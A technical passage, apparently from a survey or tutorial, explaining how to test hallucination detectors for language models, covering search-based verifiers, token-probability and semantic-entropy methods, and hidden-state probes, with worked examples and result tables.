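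The *S.W.A.T.* question led to the opposite mistake. Searching with the question alone found nothing about the composer, and the verifier accepted the model's false answer, Michel Legrand and Al Burton. When the query also included that answer, the search found the passage about De Vorzon and the verifier rejected the answer.

A wrong answer can therefore improve a search. The question used the spelling "SWAT", but the model's answer used "S.W.A.T.", as the Wikipedia passage does, and this may have helped a method that matches words. But a wrong name can also bring up passages about the wrong person. Su and colleagues write that adding the answer consistently improved results, but in their table it helped the prompted checker in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the trained classifier in only 6.

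The verifier raised a false alarm in one case and missed an error in the other, so a different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The results file should record whether the search found relevant evidence, so that the tester can score answers without such evidence separately or use another detector for them.

Running more searches doesn't always make a detector more accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports two errors by SAFE, which sends five Google queries for each claim but reads only the snippets on the results page. SAFE rejected a true statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because the evidence was in his Wikipedia article and not in the snippets. It also accepted a false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after reading repetitive, misleading snippets. Another system judged that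 claim correctly by sending one query and reading the top five results carefully.

Even a good search often fails to settle whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. Another 40% were inconclusive because the results left part of the claim unconfirmed, and the results conflicted for the remaining 2.2%. VeriScore labels every claim that isn't supported as "unsupported", so, as in LLM-AggreFact, a true claim that is missing from the evidence counts the same as a false one.

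### Testing each stage separately

A wrong final verdict doesn't show which step failed. To find out, a tester can check the steps one at a time:

- For splitting, compare the program's claims with a list written by people, and count the missing and invented ones. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a standard way to evaluate this step.
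- For retrieval, measure how often the evidence that annotators marked is among the passages the checker receives.
- For judging, give the checker the annotators' evidence directly. Any remaining errors can't be due to the search.
- For the checker's own knowledge, run it with no evidence, as in the FEVER check described earlier.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. They first limited the search to small collections containing only evidence that annotators had selected. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence.

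The program still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the checker had all the evidence. It reached no decision in 15 of them, and in the other 18 its decision was overruled by automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The checker correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

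Pavlíček and colleagues then had the same program search about 20 million Wikipedia passages, or all the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. A verifier can therefore score much higher when it is given the evidence than when it has to search for it.

### Conflicting sources and changing facts

FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself. This is mostly reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but Min and colleagues found an exception. A Wikipedia table listed one award for the film *Kick* as a directing debut, while the article's text mentioned several awards. In such cases, the verdict depends on which passage the search finds.

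A verifier with only two possible verdicts cannot report that the evidence conflicts. Adding a separate verdict for conflicting evidence lets the program ask a person to decide, but current systems are bad at recognising these cases. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting evidence or too little evidence. When they tested their own program on FEVER, which has no label for conflicts, they counted a verdict of "conflicting" as "not enough information".

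Mismatches also arise because facts change over time. The copy of Wikipedia that Su and colleagues searched dates from December 2018, so it can't confirm a newer model's correct statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election. Searching the live web would help, but a correct verifier loses points if the dataset's reference answer is also out of date. The tester should set a date for the question and use labels and evidence that match it.

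Live searches make a test hard to repeat, and they may return a published fact-check of the claim being tested. Saving the retrieved pages lets other researchers repeat the steps after the search and look for such fact-checks.

### Verifiers that search the web in several steps

Newer verifiers let a language model decide what to search for next. FIRE (2025) decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again. DeepFact-Eval, described in *DeepFact* (2026), reads a whole report for context and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a verifier to look for evidence both for and against a claim and rewards it for searching efficiently.

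In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to group claims about the same person or thing. If the model is confident about every claim in a group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches and writes a short note that it can reuse for related claims.

Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with earlier systems on human-annotated answers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this dataset and a second one.

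| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 and ran about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, but it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did better without searching than any of the five older search systems. The systems also use different language models, so this result doesn't show that evidence is unnecessary.

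Another weakness of the comparison is that it scores a verdict only if the system's claim is worded like one in the annotators' list. The F1 score for this matching was 74% for EAVer but only 31% for FActScore and 32% for FIRE, so the systems were partly graded on different claims.

Pavlíček and colleagues found no consistent benefit from searching in several steps. With small collections of evidence, the multi-step methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search. With the full collections, they changed which passages the checker read but didn't recover the lost accuracy. EAVer's result is compatible with this finding, since its model was trained to judge claims as well as to search, and it searched less than the older systems.

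Web search may help more with the political claims that journalists check than with claims from Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Tian and colleagues in which a web-searching program improved verdicts on political claims but not on the Wikipedia claims in FEVER. A tester should therefore compare any multi-step verifier with a single search on the same answers, using the same checker, and count model calls as well as searches. The EAVer comparison counts searches but not model calls, which can be a large part of the cost.

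## Detectors that use token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest hallucination detectors need no evidence. They are based on the assumption that a model is less certain and less consistent when it is wrong. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, because the name does not identify a particular person. The model is then likely to give a wrong profession, and may well give a different one on a second run.

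### Scores from token probabilities

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer were on average:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, and a model that drew every token from four equally likely options would have a perplexity of 4. The perplexity of "all the", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, is 1.72.

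Dividing by n keeps a long answer from getting a high score just for being long, but averaging can hide one doubtful word. For example, if a ten-token sentence contains a name with a probability of 0.1 and nine other tokens at 0.95, its perplexity is 1.32, the same as for a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tested a score based only on the least probable token, which easily separates these two cases.

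Entropy takes into account the tokens the model could have written as well as the one it did:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If "footballer" has a probability of 0.97 and three other words have 0.01 each, H is 0.17. If four professions have 0.25 each, H is 1.39.

Length-normalised entropy can mean two different things. One version averages H over the tokens of a single answer. The other, which Li and colleagues include in OpenHalDet, uses M sampled answers:

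−(1/M) × Σ (1/nₘ) ln P(answerₘ | question)

where nₘ is the number of tokens in answer m. Suppose three sampled answers have one, two and four tokens and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61. Dividing by length gives 0.69, 0.69 and 1.15, and the average is 0.85. Without the division, the longest answer would contribute more than two-thirds of the total.

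In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. Using it means assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which may be false. In their tests, it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, but none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are a few words long.

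### Asking the model about its own answer

A tester can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The P(True) method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the replies "True" and "False". As with FActScore's checker, the error score is the probability of "False" divided by the sum of the two, so probabilities of 0.55 for "True" and 0.15 for "False" give a score of 0.21. Some programs use the probability of "False" as the score, without dividing.

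Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a more elaborate version. The prompt also included several other answers the model had generated to the same question, and up to 20 worked examples with the right verdicts. This version therefore needs labelled data, even though it doesn't involve training a classifier. Its average AUROC was 0.698, and it seemed to do better with larger models.

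Results also depend on the model family. On TriviaQA, Su and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for P(True) with Qwen2.5-14B but 0.39 with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score is worse than guessing, so the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its correct ones.

Stated confidence is simpler still, and works with any chatbot. The tester asks the model for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and subtracts that number from 1 to get an error score. However, the number is generated text, and may not match the token probabilities or the facts. Models may also use only a few values. Suppose a model states 0.9 for every correct answer and for nine out of ten wrong ones, and 0.5 for the remaining wrong one. Most pairs of a correct and a wrong answer then have the same score, so AUROC is only 0.55. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence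 varied strongly between tasks and models.

### Comparing answers with SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions among several answers to one prompt. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a biography at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. They compared each sentence of the first biography with each of the other 20 and averaged the results.

Of the five methods tested for comparing a sentence with sampled answers, two did best. One uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. The other prompts a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

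Suppose the sentence is "Jane Austen died in Bath". Of the 20 sampled biographies, five name Bath, 12 name Winchester and three don't mention her death. A prompted model should answer "no" for the 15 that don't name Bath, giving an error score of 0.75. Samples that leave out her death count against the sentence as much as those that contradict it, so a true but minor detail that appears in only four of the 20 samples would score 0.80.

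The table below shows the 2023 results as the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common errors are. A detector that scored sentences at random would get 73%, because 73% of the sentences in this test were wrong.

| Method | What it needs | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Nothing | 73.0 |
| Average log-probability (same ranking as perplexity) | GPT-3's token probabilities | 83.2 |
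| Least probable token | GPT-3's token probabilities | 87.5 |
| Word that is rarest in the samples | 20 more answers | 85.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 20 more answers | 92.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompted model | 20 more answers | 93.4 |

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The prompted version performed about the same on sentences, but its scores for whole biographies correlated more closely with human ratings (0.86, up from 0.78). The Wikipedia text was therefore more useful than the samples for judging a biography's overall accuracy.

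Later tests were less favourable to SelfCheckGPT. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) built a second test set from 460 passages by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a wider range of subjects. Only 22% of the sentences contained errors, so scoring sentences at random would get 22%. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT reached 47%, and the version with an entailment classifier reached only 33%.

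In UniFact, length-normalised entropy beat the entailment version in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The answers were short, and detectors that needed extra samples had five. Su and colleagues don't list length-normalised entropy among those detectors, so it apparently used a single answer. A tester should therefore check that repeated answers improve on a score that takes almost no extra computation.

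### Semantic entropy

Entropy calculated from whole answers is flawed because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Merging the two answers that mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

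Semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings of a model's answers. The program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. An entailment classifier or a language model checks this. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the program can use each group's share of the answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well.

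Suppose a model answers the *S.W.A.T.* question ten times. Six answers name Michel Legrand, three name Barry De Vorzon and one names Lalo Schifrin. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If all ten answers agreed, the result would be 0. If all ten disagreed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

This score is calculated for the question, not for any one answer, so it is 0.90 whether the main answer, the one being checked, names Legrand, De Vorzon or Schifrin. The share of samples that disagree with the main answer would be 0.4 for Legrand, 0.7 for De Vorzon and 0.9 for Schifrin. That share is not a better score here, because it would rate the false Legrand answer as the safest.

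The number of samples also limits how finely the frequency version can rank answers. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways (all five together, four and one, and so on), so a test with thousands of questions will have many ties. Ten answers can split into groups in 42 ways.

Grouping mistakes also affect the score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

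In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using correctness labels based on ROUGE. The method had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the benefit came from grouping the answers by meaning.

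The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues covered 30 combinations of models and tasks, again with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Later figures conflict. In UniFact, the method scored between 0.31 and 0.55.

The two original studies also differ on sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, which balanced variety against accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 and didn't find the method particularly sensitive to such settings. At a temperature of 0, the samples would normally be identical, so every question would score 0.

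### Correct answers with varied wording, and falsehoods that never vary

A model can be certain of a fact but have many ways to express it. In one UniFact example, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then added that Nirvana's drummer Dave Grohl had formed Foo Fighters in 1994. In another, the model correctly named John Ford as the director of *Stagecoach* and added that many people consider the film one of the greatest westerns.

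Su and colleagues report that hallucination detectors raised false alarms on both answers. The model could have phrased the extra sentences in many ways, which lowered the probability of each token. The detectors correctly accepted "There are 50 states in the United States", which can be phrased in fewer ways.

Semantic entropy should help when answers differ only in wording, but extra details can still put answers that give the same name in different groups. For example, "John Ford" may be grouped separately from a longer answer that also calls *Stagecoach* a great western, because the short answer doesn't imply the extra claim. Asking the model for a brief answer reduces this problem. A tester who uses token probabilities can also score only the name.

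The opposite failure, in which a model repeats a learned falsehood every time, is harder to fix. Semantic entropy is 0 in this case, the lowest possible score, so any threshold low enough to catch the error would also flag every other answer.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle detect other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, and the share will depend on the model and the questions.

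If a detector scores answers by how much they vary across samples, wrong answers that the model repeats every time limit its AUROC. Suppose 40% of a model's wrong answers and 70% of its correct answers never vary, so they score 0. Each of these wrong answers ties with 70% of the correct ones and scores lower than the rest. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the average for these wrong answers is 0.35. Even if the other 60% of wrong answers outscored every correct one, AUROC would be only 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.74, however many samples were drawn.

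### What step-by-step reasoning does to the signals

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. This usually makes the answers more accurate, but it can make the remaining errors harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) first tested this on multiple-choice questions, measuring the probabilities of the answer options with and without reasoning.

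On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 81% to 92% and cut the entropy of its answers by more than half. But the AUROC of a detector based on these probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. For a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, it fell from 0.72 to 0.64. AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons the paper reports for these two models, across three datasets and three styles of reasoning prompt.

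There are two plausible explanations. By the time the model gives its answer, it has already written an argument for that answer, which makes the answer a likely continuation even if the argument is wrong. Reasoning may also correct the mistakes the model was least certain about, so that it is confident in a higher proportion of the mistakes that remain.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on longer answers, using four models, four datasets, three reasoning prompts and two labelling methods. AUROC fell with reasoning in 440 of the 768 comparisons (57%). It would fall in about half if reasoning had no overall effect, so this result is weaker than the one for multiple-choice questions.

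The labelling method seems to account for much of the decline. In the paper's separate counts for seven of the detectors, AUROC fell in 221 of 336 comparisons (66%) with labels based on matching text and in 177 of 336 (53%) with labels based on meaning. Because reasoning changes how a model words its answers, some of the apparent decline in detector performance may come from changes in the labels.

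The detectors also differed, although each figure below combines both kinds of label:

| Detector | Comparisons in which AUROC fell (out of 96) |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompted model | 68 |
| Perplexity | 64 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 56 |
| EigenScore (differences between the hidden states of repeated answers) | 48 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods in which a model evaluates its own output, including stated confidence, worsen most, and those that measure consistency worsen least. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the answer included a claim to rely on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and the stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, a few times. But the paper's totals imply that stated confidence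 got worse in only 42 of 96 comparisons, so the example may not be typical.

Testers should therefore measure detectors with the same reasoning setting users will have. A detector's score on a model that answers directly may overstate how well the detector works when the same model reasons first.

### Scoring single claims in a long answer

Semantic entropy suits answers that make one claim. If a model writes two biographies of the same person, one may discuss the person's family and the other their career, so the texts differ in meaning without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For "Jane Austen died in Bath", one question could be "Where did Jane Austen die?" The original model then answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the semantic entropy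 of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions.

They tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) adapted to long texts and asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

FactSelfCheck, introduced by Sawczyn and colleagues, instead compares claims with complete alternative answers, called samples. A language model turns each sentence into facts with three parts, such as (Jane Austen, died in, Bath). The version that needs the least computation also extracts facts from each sample and counts how many samples contain the same fact. If five of 20 do, the error score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. To make matches more likely, the prompt includes an instruction to reuse the names and relations found in the original answer. A second version uses a language model to check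 whether each sample supports the fact.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested this on 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies. GPT-4o had labelled the facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. The version that reads the samples' text scored 93.4%, again by area under the precision-recall curve. SelfCheckGPT scored 86.2% when each fact received the average score of the sentences containing it.

At the thresholds the researchers used, FactSelfCheck and SelfCheckGPT both flagged about 95% of the unsupported facts. FactSelfCheck wrongly flagged fewer of the supported facts than SelfCheckGPT, but it still flagged 47% of them, compared with 68%.

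FactSelfCheck had no clear advantage over SelfCheckGPT on whole sentences. It scored slightly lower on the biographies (92.5% against 93.6%). On the second test set, the counting version was slightly better at finding wrong sentences (48.5% against 46.9%) but barely better than chance at identifying correct ones.

Locating the error more precisely did help with corrections. When GPT-4o received a list of doubtful facts, 31% of the sentences in its corrected biographies were factual. The figure was 25% when it received a list of doubtful sentences and 23% when it received neither.

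### Costs in extra answers and model calls

The GPT-3 biographies average eight sentences and about 23 extracted facts. The table uses these averages for SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck. For the other methods, it uses a short answer to one question.

| Detector | Extra answers | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, or entropy of one answer | 0 | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | 0 | 1 short reply |
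| P(True), basic version | 0 | 1 short reply |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Up to 90 entailment checks |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 20 | 160 runs of a small classifier |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompted model | 20 | 160 model calls |
| FactSelfCheck, counting matching facts | 20 | 30 model calls |
| FactSelfCheck, reading the samples' text | 20 | About 470 model calls |

The 90 checks for semantic entropy are the worst case, when all ten answers differ in meaning and the program checks each pair in both directions. It usually needs far fewer because it compares each new answer with only one member of each group. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids generating the extra answers.

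Using fewer samples saves money and makes detection only slightly worse on the biographies. The correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. Sawczyn and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first five samples. With five, the more expensive version of FactSelfCheck needs about 125 calls instead of 470.

Li and colleagues found that collecting the signals often accounts for most of a detector's computation. Reasoning models add to this computation because each extra answer may include its own reasoning. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, ten more answers take 10,200 tokens, compared with 200 without the reasoning.

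## Detectors trained on recorded internal states

A probe doesn't require the model to generate extra answers, because it scores hidden states that the model has already computed for its first answer. But it must first be trained on examples, and its accuracy depends on how closely new answers resemble them.

### Training a probe

Training and testing take four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer at layer 16. Each answer then supplies one vector.
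2. Pair each vector with its label, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.
3. Train a small classifier on most of the pairs.
4. Score the remaining answers with it and calculate AUROC.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

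Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the vector, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a vector has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5. If their weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b is −0.5, then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the score is 0.65. Many detectors use a small neural network instead, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, often more than there are training answers. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 1,000 answers perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its results on new answers matter. Testers should choose the layer on a separate validation set, because trying all 32 layers on the test answers and reporting only the best result inflates the score. They should also keep all answers to the same question in the same set, because otherwise the probe can score well by linking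 a question to the labels it had in training.

### SAPLMA: true and false statements

One of the first detectors of this kind was SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained it on 6,084 statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five topics, they built the statements from tables of facts. True statements used the value from the right row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and false ones used a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the statements about general science, the sixth topic, and two people checked them.

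The researchers ran each statement through the target model and recorded its hidden states. They trained a small neural network on the states from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. With the middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT, an older model of similar size, the best layer averaged 71%. The same classifier reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, a much smaller language model, so the wording of the statements alone probably didn't reveal which were false.

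However, a detector that works on false statements a model reads may not work on those it writes. A model trained on many chemistry pages may compute something unusual when it reads that hydrogen's atomic number is 34, but it would be unlikely to write that. Azaria and Mitchell therefore also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT had written and people had checked. Its accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer.

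AUROC on these sentences was better, at 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.60 for BERT. Accuracy was lower because the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, when only 49% were. Using some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%. A probe can therefore rank new text fairly well but still need a new threshold. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th.

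### MIND: automatic labels from Wikipedia

Su, Wang and colleagues designed MIND to learn from the target model's own writing without human labels. A program cuts a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen named entity, such as a person or organisation, and has the model continue the text. The program labels the continuation correct if it starts with the same name, and a hallucination if the name doesn't appear anywhere in its first sentence.

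In one example, the article on Alan Turing says he proposed marriage in 1941 to his colleague Joan Clarke. The program cuts the text before her name, and the model continues with "Joan Clarke, who was also a mathematician and cryptanalyst", so the label is "correct". In another example, the article says Einstein found a permanent position at the Swiss Patent Office, but the model generates "University of Zurich", so the label is "hallucination".

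Because the program only compares names, it can mislabel both true and false continuations. The second and third continuations below are invented to show this:

| Continuation | True? | MIND's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Joan Clarke, who was also a mathematician and cryptanalyst" | Yes | Correct |
| "Clarke, but the engagement was short" | Yes | Hallucination, because "Joan Clarke" is missing |
| "Joan Clarke, and they married a year later" | No | Correct, because it starts with the right name |

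The layer comparison described earlier used these automatic labels. A combination of vectors from the last layer was the most accurate option, at 71.9%. MIND uses only that layer's vector at the last token, which was almost as accurate. Because some labels are wrong, even a perfect detector of factual errors would score below 100%.

The first layer's 65% is surprisingly high, because the model has hardly processed the text at that point. The classifier may have learned which kinds of text tend to lead to a mismatch. For example, a model may rarely reproduce the exact name after certain phrases, whether or not what it writes is true.

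HELM provides a better test because people labelled its sentences. The table shows results for single sentences. The first column covers Falcon, GPT-J, OPT and the base Llama 2, and the others cover the two Llama 2 chat models.

| Detector | AUC, four base models | AUC, chat 7B | AUC, chat 13B | Correlation with labels, chat 7B | Correlation with labels, chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
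| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Six scores from token probabilities or entropy | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.44 | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.24 |
| SAPLMA | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The probability scores look worse than guessing on the chat models. If AUC here means AUROC, reversing the score with an AUC of 0.27 would give 0.73, well above MIND's 0.60 on the same model. But the correlations don't fit this reading. One entropy score on the 13-billion-parameter chat model has an AUC of 0.44 but a positive correlation of 0.24, and SAPLMA on OPT has an AUC of 0.62 but a negative correlation of −0.14.

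Su, Wang and colleagues define AUC only as "Area Under the Curve". They may have measured the area under the precision-recall curve, as Manakul and colleagues did for SelfCheckGPT. Guessing doesn't score 0.5 on that measure, so a low value wouldn't mean that the scores were reversed. The correlations are a safer guide. MIND had the highest correlation for single sentences on all six models, but on whole passages SelfCheckGPT's was slightly higher for the larger chat model (0.41 against 0.38).

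MIND was also fast. The 7-billion-parameter chat model took 1.52 seconds on average to write an answer. MIND added 0.05 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT added about 15 seconds.

SAPLMA's scores had almost no correlation with the labels. Su, Wang and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to its training statements, which the target models had not written.

### Hidden states without correctness labels

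EigenScore needs no training. It measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ, using one hidden-state vector from each answer. It puts the similarities between the vectors in a matrix and averages the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how widely the vectors spread in different directions. A higher score means more disagreement. In a simplified case with two answers, each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the vectors have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the score is (0.64 − 2.30) / 2 = −0.83. If that similarity is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8, and the score rises to −0.02.

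*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. To train them, the tester has to draw several answers to each question and group them by meaning, but doesn't need to label any as correct or incorrect. The probe learns to predict inconsistency, so, like semantic entropy, it should miss falsehoods that a model repeats every time.

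| Detector | What it reads | What it needs for training | Extra work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | One vector per statement | Statements labelled true or false | Almost none |
| MIND | Last layer, last token | Wikipedia articles and the model's continuations | Almost none |
| EigenScore | One vector from each of several answers | Nothing | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | States from one answer | Several answers to each training question | Almost none |

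Some probes predict errors before the model has written anything. *FactCheckmate* (2024) tests whether such a probe only learns to recognise difficult questions. When the probe received the model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them, its accuracy fell to about 50%. The paper concludes that question difficulty doesn't explain the result. But the experiment rules out only clues that the probe could find in the embeddings. Later layers may still represent how hard or obscure a question is.

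### Do probes detect truth or recall?

A model can produce a false answer by the same process as a correct one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true.

They give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. This association can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can also lead the model to say falsely that he was born there. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" as her birthplace.

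To test the idea, the researchers turned facts from the database Wikidata into 12,293 prompts of this kind, had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them, and compared the completions with the recorded facts. They then divided the wrong completions into two groups by how strongly they depended on the subject. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the words that name the subject, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

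Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, and tested each on 200 errors and 200 correct answers. The figures are average AUROCs over five random splits of Llama's answers:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
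| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (last row) contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they identify unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. The probes may therefore be largely detecting how obscure the subject is.

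The way the researchers defined the groups also makes the contrast larger. They defined unassociated errors as those that depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, so it isn't surprising that internal signals can separate them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements. As a more independent check, they altered the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, and found that both mattered for correct answers and for associated errors.

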